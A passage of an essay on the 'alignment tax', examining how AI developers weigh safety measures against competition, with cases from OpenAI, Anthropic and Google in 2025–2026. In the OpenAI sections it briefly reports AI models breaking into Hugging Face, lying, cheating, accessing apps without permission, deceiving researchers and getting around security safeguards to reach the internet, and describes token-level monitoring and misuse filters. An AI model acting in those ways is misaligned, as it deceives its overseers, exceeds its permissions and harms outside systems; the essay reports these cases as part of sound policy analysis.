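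Google DeepMind has no comparable arrangement. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. They can keep a safety measure that outside investors oppose, but nobody can stop them from dropping it. Alphabet also made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, so it can pay for safety out of its other businesses.

OpenAI's history shows that legal control may give a board little power over a company that needs outside money. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A board that tried to impose a safety measure against the wishes of staff and investors could expect the same response, although this dispute wasn't about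 a particular measure. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and reserved the right to halve that amount if the company didn't reorganise by the end of the year.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing. That would cover its computing bill for about three and a half years at the rate it spent in the second quarter, so it now depends less on new investors. But it plans to spend far more on computing, and its shareholders can now sell on any trading day if they dislike a decision.

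### A hundred constraints

Cost may not be the main obstacle to safety work inside a company. In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah described how safety work gets into a product. Shah, who commented on Shlegeris's post about ten concerned employees, is head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, but he was speaking for himself and not for Google.

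Shah thinks people who want safer AI are mistaken when they treat the companies as adversaries, as they often do, and he advises them to think of the companies as "apathetic" towards them. He accepts that some people there do care, because DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team since before he joined and didn't have to. But improving safety is difficult because Gemini, Google's main AI model, is a single set of parameters that has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly, working in many languages and behaving safely. A change meant to improve one of these can damage others in unforeseen ways.

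A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a safety change has a 1% chance of upsetting each of 100 other constraints, independently of the rest. The chance that it upsets at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Engineers would have to check for all of them, find the one that broke and try again. Shah concludes that a company can make only a few safety changes at a time, even though he knows of many that would help. Anyone proposing a change should explain exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else. His team increasingly needs people to carry out obvious improvements rather than look for the ideal one and write a paper about it.

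The work of fitting a safety measure into a model is a development tax, and it has little to do with how much computing the measure uses. A developer could adopt a change that adds 5% to computing before one that adds 0.1%, if the smaller one is harder to fit in. Even a measure with a negative tax might be delayed for this reason. So a company that leaves out a safety method that adds little computing may have reasons other than price competition.

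Shah's account also helps explain which measures companies adopt. Filters that check inputs and outputs from outside the model don't disturb the other constraints, and engineers can update them quickly. He warns that they can't solve every problem.

Competition still matters in this account because it makes time scarce. Shah says that companies try to keep launch schedules as short as possible, and his advisory team has limited room to push back when it wants more time for tests. If Shah objects to a launch, he goes to his manager, who also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training, and she can raise the objection with her superiors. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them all. Shah doesn't want a veto because he thinks it would set his team against the rest of the company. This is one employee's account of his own company, and he may judge it more kindly than an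 outsider would, but he is well placed to see why safety proposals stall.

### OpenAI's slowdowns in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own over the next five months.

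After one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources to safety while training was on hold.

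The cost of OpenAI's safety measures is unusually clear. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for about two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest training run on hold. Its new monitoring checks every token a model produces, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20% to computing. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models and, from 7 August, whenever Astra used tools.

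A 20% overhead is twice the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. With a fixed number of chips, a developer could do only 83% as much training (1/1.2). But OpenAI monitors only some of its work. If that work took a quarter of its computing, the overhead would add 5% to the total. OpenAI was concentrating the tax where it saw the most danger, much as Gooen proposed.

The pause doesn't seem to have driven customers away. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and so many people used it that the company ran short of computing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A shortage like that increases the revenue lost to monitoring, because the same chips could serve paying customers, but reduces the revenue lost to a delayed release, because the company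 couldn't have served everyone who wanted the new model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would hold the model back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls this a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

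OpenAI held back its best model even though it had no lead to protect it. Earlier that month, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had described Anthropic as winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game. Under the strict claim, a company that is behind would not hold back its best model. But the cost was limited, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra weeks before and two smaller GPT-6 models the previous week, and it kept selling all three. Its revenue was running at about $3.3 billion a month. If the new model would have raised that by 5%, holding it back cost about $170 million for each month until a replacement arrived. OpenAI soon released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

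The harm was also not entirely external, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them or opens applications it has no permission to use. Some of this caution was therefore ordinary quality control. There was also political pressure, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Later that month, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

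### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's main sacrifice for safety, which followed no such incident, was to delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. It is at least six weeks long, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

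Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. As an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable ones. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

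The six-week delay appears to postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario that Gan used. The model's median estimate is a postponement of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Over a two-year path, a delay of 2 to 3 days equals a 0.3 to 0.4% tax on research speed.

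For customers, six weeks is a long time. With prices falling tenfold a year, as in the earlier estimate, a product that arrives six weeks late is equivalent, for as long as the lag lasts, to one that costs about 30% more:

10^(42/365) ≈ 1.30

The true commercial cost should be lower, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models and may recover some of the lost time before release. Still, an alignment tax can be commercially large while barely setting a developer back in the race to advanced AI.

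The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland estimates that if a developer kept to it throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait, and this limits the delay. A month is still a serious handicap if rivals are a few months apart and don't wait too.

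Critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would rather see a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Both may be right about what safety requires. A company that accepts a small alignment tax but refuses a large one is behaving as the threshold claim predicts.

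Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day it announced the delay, and 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that they closed 15.86% up, adding $190 billion to the company's value. The delay doesn't explain the whole rise. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters, and other AI companies also rose that day, including Alphabet by 7.4%. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which investors may have read as a sign of how capable its models were. But the shares would probably not have risen so much if investors had thought a six-week delay would lose Anthropic the race.

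### A filter that became cheaper

Anthropic's filters against misuse are the best-documented case of an alignment tax falling. These filters, called constitutional classifiers, are separate models that read requests and answers and block help with things such as biological weapons. An early prototype refused far too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a better version that added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In May 2025 the company began using filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time.

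By January 2026 Anthropic had a new design. A check that takes little computing uses the model's internal signals to screen every conversation, and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that takes more. The company put the extra computing at about 1% and wrongful refusals at about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Anthropic spends about 48% of its revenue on computing, according to its accounts. If half of that went on answering users, a 23.7% overhead on all of those answers would take 5.7% of revenue, more than half of a 10% operating margin. A 1% overhead would take about 0.24%. Anthropic kept the filters even though OpenAI and Google had models of similar quality throughout. It said it used them because it could no longer rule out that its best model would help someone make a weapon. That harm would fall mostly on people who aren't its customers.

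The fall in cost, which took roughly a year, supports Christiano's case for research that reduces the tax. Much of the saving came from using the expensive filter rarely. A filter is the sort of measure Shah describes as easy to change, since it leaves the model's parameters alone. A safety method that requires retraining the model might not become cheaper as fast.

### Promises that gave way to competition

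Anthropic has also given up a promise that could have delayed it by far more than six weeks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company committed to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pushed ahead.

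Nobody can quantify this cost, because the old promise could have meant a pause of any length. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that month and at $965 billion in May, though growing sales explain the increase better than the policy does.

Shah had predicted something like this. In his interview, given before the third version came out, he argued that a company can always get out of a promise made in a blog post, and pointed out that Anthropic had already weakened the wording of earlier versions. He thought such changes were sensible because researchers change their minds about what works. A company that had promised three years ago to train its models on plenty of alignment research might now regret it, because many researchers would prefer to leave such material out. He found Google's statements easier to trust because the company is so reluctant to commit to anything.

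His argument explains why a company might drop a promise to use a particular method. It is less convincing as a reason to drop a promise to stop when safety measures are inadequate, because that promise doesn't depend on which measures turn out to be best. Kaplan's reason, that rivals wouldn't stop, is the one the strict claim predicts. Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run without any promise requiring it, while it was widely seen as leading. This fits well with the new policy, under which Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety when it is ahead but keeps the right not to when it is behind.

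OpenAI adopted a similar condition earlier, in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. The company may now relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google's equivalent document is vaguer, and allows that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

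The clause is almost the model of identical products written as company policy, since one developer's decision to skip a safety measure can release a rival from it. But OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, so the clause would only lower the tax. OpenAI argued that strict rules achieve less once someone else has already created the risk. The clause may be dropped, because OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

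### Computing, testing and paperwork

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In May 2024 both resigned, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20%.

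The promised share was smaller than it sounds. If the pledge meant a fixed amount of computing each year, and OpenAI's supply doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5% by the fourth year. OpenAI also had an unusually large lead when it made the pledge. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a year later, so close competition can't fully explain why the team never got the computing. Leike's point that a tax discourages even a developer without competitors fits better, as does Shah's picture of a company whose teams all want the same scarce resources. Investors didn't seem to mind, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $157 billion that October.

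Testing time also shrank. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to look for dangers in o3, its next reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition. One said that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The company faced close competition when it released o3 on 16 April, three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

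Shah thinks people put too much weight on tests just before release. In his view, Google can often rely on tests of an earlier model, because abilities tend to improve smoothly from one model to the next. This requires setting danger thresholds low enough to leave a margin. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which small changes in training can alter a lot. Less testing before a release is therefore a loss for alignment, even if it matters less for measuring what a model can do.

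Of the safety measures that developers have skipped, safety reports take the least work. A safety report describes the tests a company ran on a model and their results. Since the tests already exist, writing the report might take a few people a few weeks. Three well-known models came out in 2025 without one.

| Model | Release | Safety report | What the developer or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
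| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | About three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | About six weeks later | The company had tested for dangerous abilities |

The adviser was Hendrycks, who has worked with xAI on safety. Customers showed no sign of caring. Google said its Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million in October.

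These omissions fit poorly with the threshold claim, because the reports required very little work and companies still didn't publish them on time. They don't fit the strict claim neatly either. Two of the three reports appeared after launch, and no rival could have won many customers by saving a few weeks of writing. A company that is short of attention and in a hurry to launch would behave this way. It would also respond well to a deadline, such as those California now sets by law.

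### Caution as an investment

Some safety practices may not have been sacrifices for the developers that adopted them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states the aim of building carefully, succeeding commercially and making safety something on which AI companies compete, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". His later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes one way this works. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers.

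If he is right, a safety measure can make up for its expense by attracting engineers. Employees have this same leverage in Shlegeris's model of the safety budget. Part of what looks like an alignment tax would then be closer to a recruitment cost. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need to know what the company would have earned otherwise.

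Karpf is more suspicious. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic called for a slower race while it was winning, making a profit and preparing to list its shares. A leader has an interest in everyone slowing down at once. That motive explains a call for shared rules much better than it explains a delay that only Anthropic accepts. A desire to look responsible before lawmakers write those rules could explain both. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had also discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. The meeting followed public warnings from former researchers and several resignations.

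Most of the cases in which developers gave something up for safety came in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and most of the broken promises came earlier. The gap between rivals was no wider in 2026, so weaker competition doesn't explain the change. More likely, the incidents made executives more worried, or made carelessness riskier by attracting regulators and protesters. In either case, developers can become willing to sacrifice more for safety without any fall in competition, and they could become less willing again if the incidents stop.

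Companies also choose what the public hears. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in a long essay, and reporters around the world covered it the same day. OpenAI disclosed only after the break-in at Hugging Face that it hadn't been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The reports of shortened tests and missing computing power came from people who talked to journalists. Companies have probably skipped other safety measures that nobody has had reason to mention, so a count of known cases would make developers look more willing to make sacrifices for safety than they are.

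The bias can also make companies look less careful than they are. A company gets little credit for a small precaution it has followed for years, and may keep a security measure secret so that attackers can't study it. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer. Evaluators with that access could reveal both missing and unannounced measures if the companies let them publish their findings.
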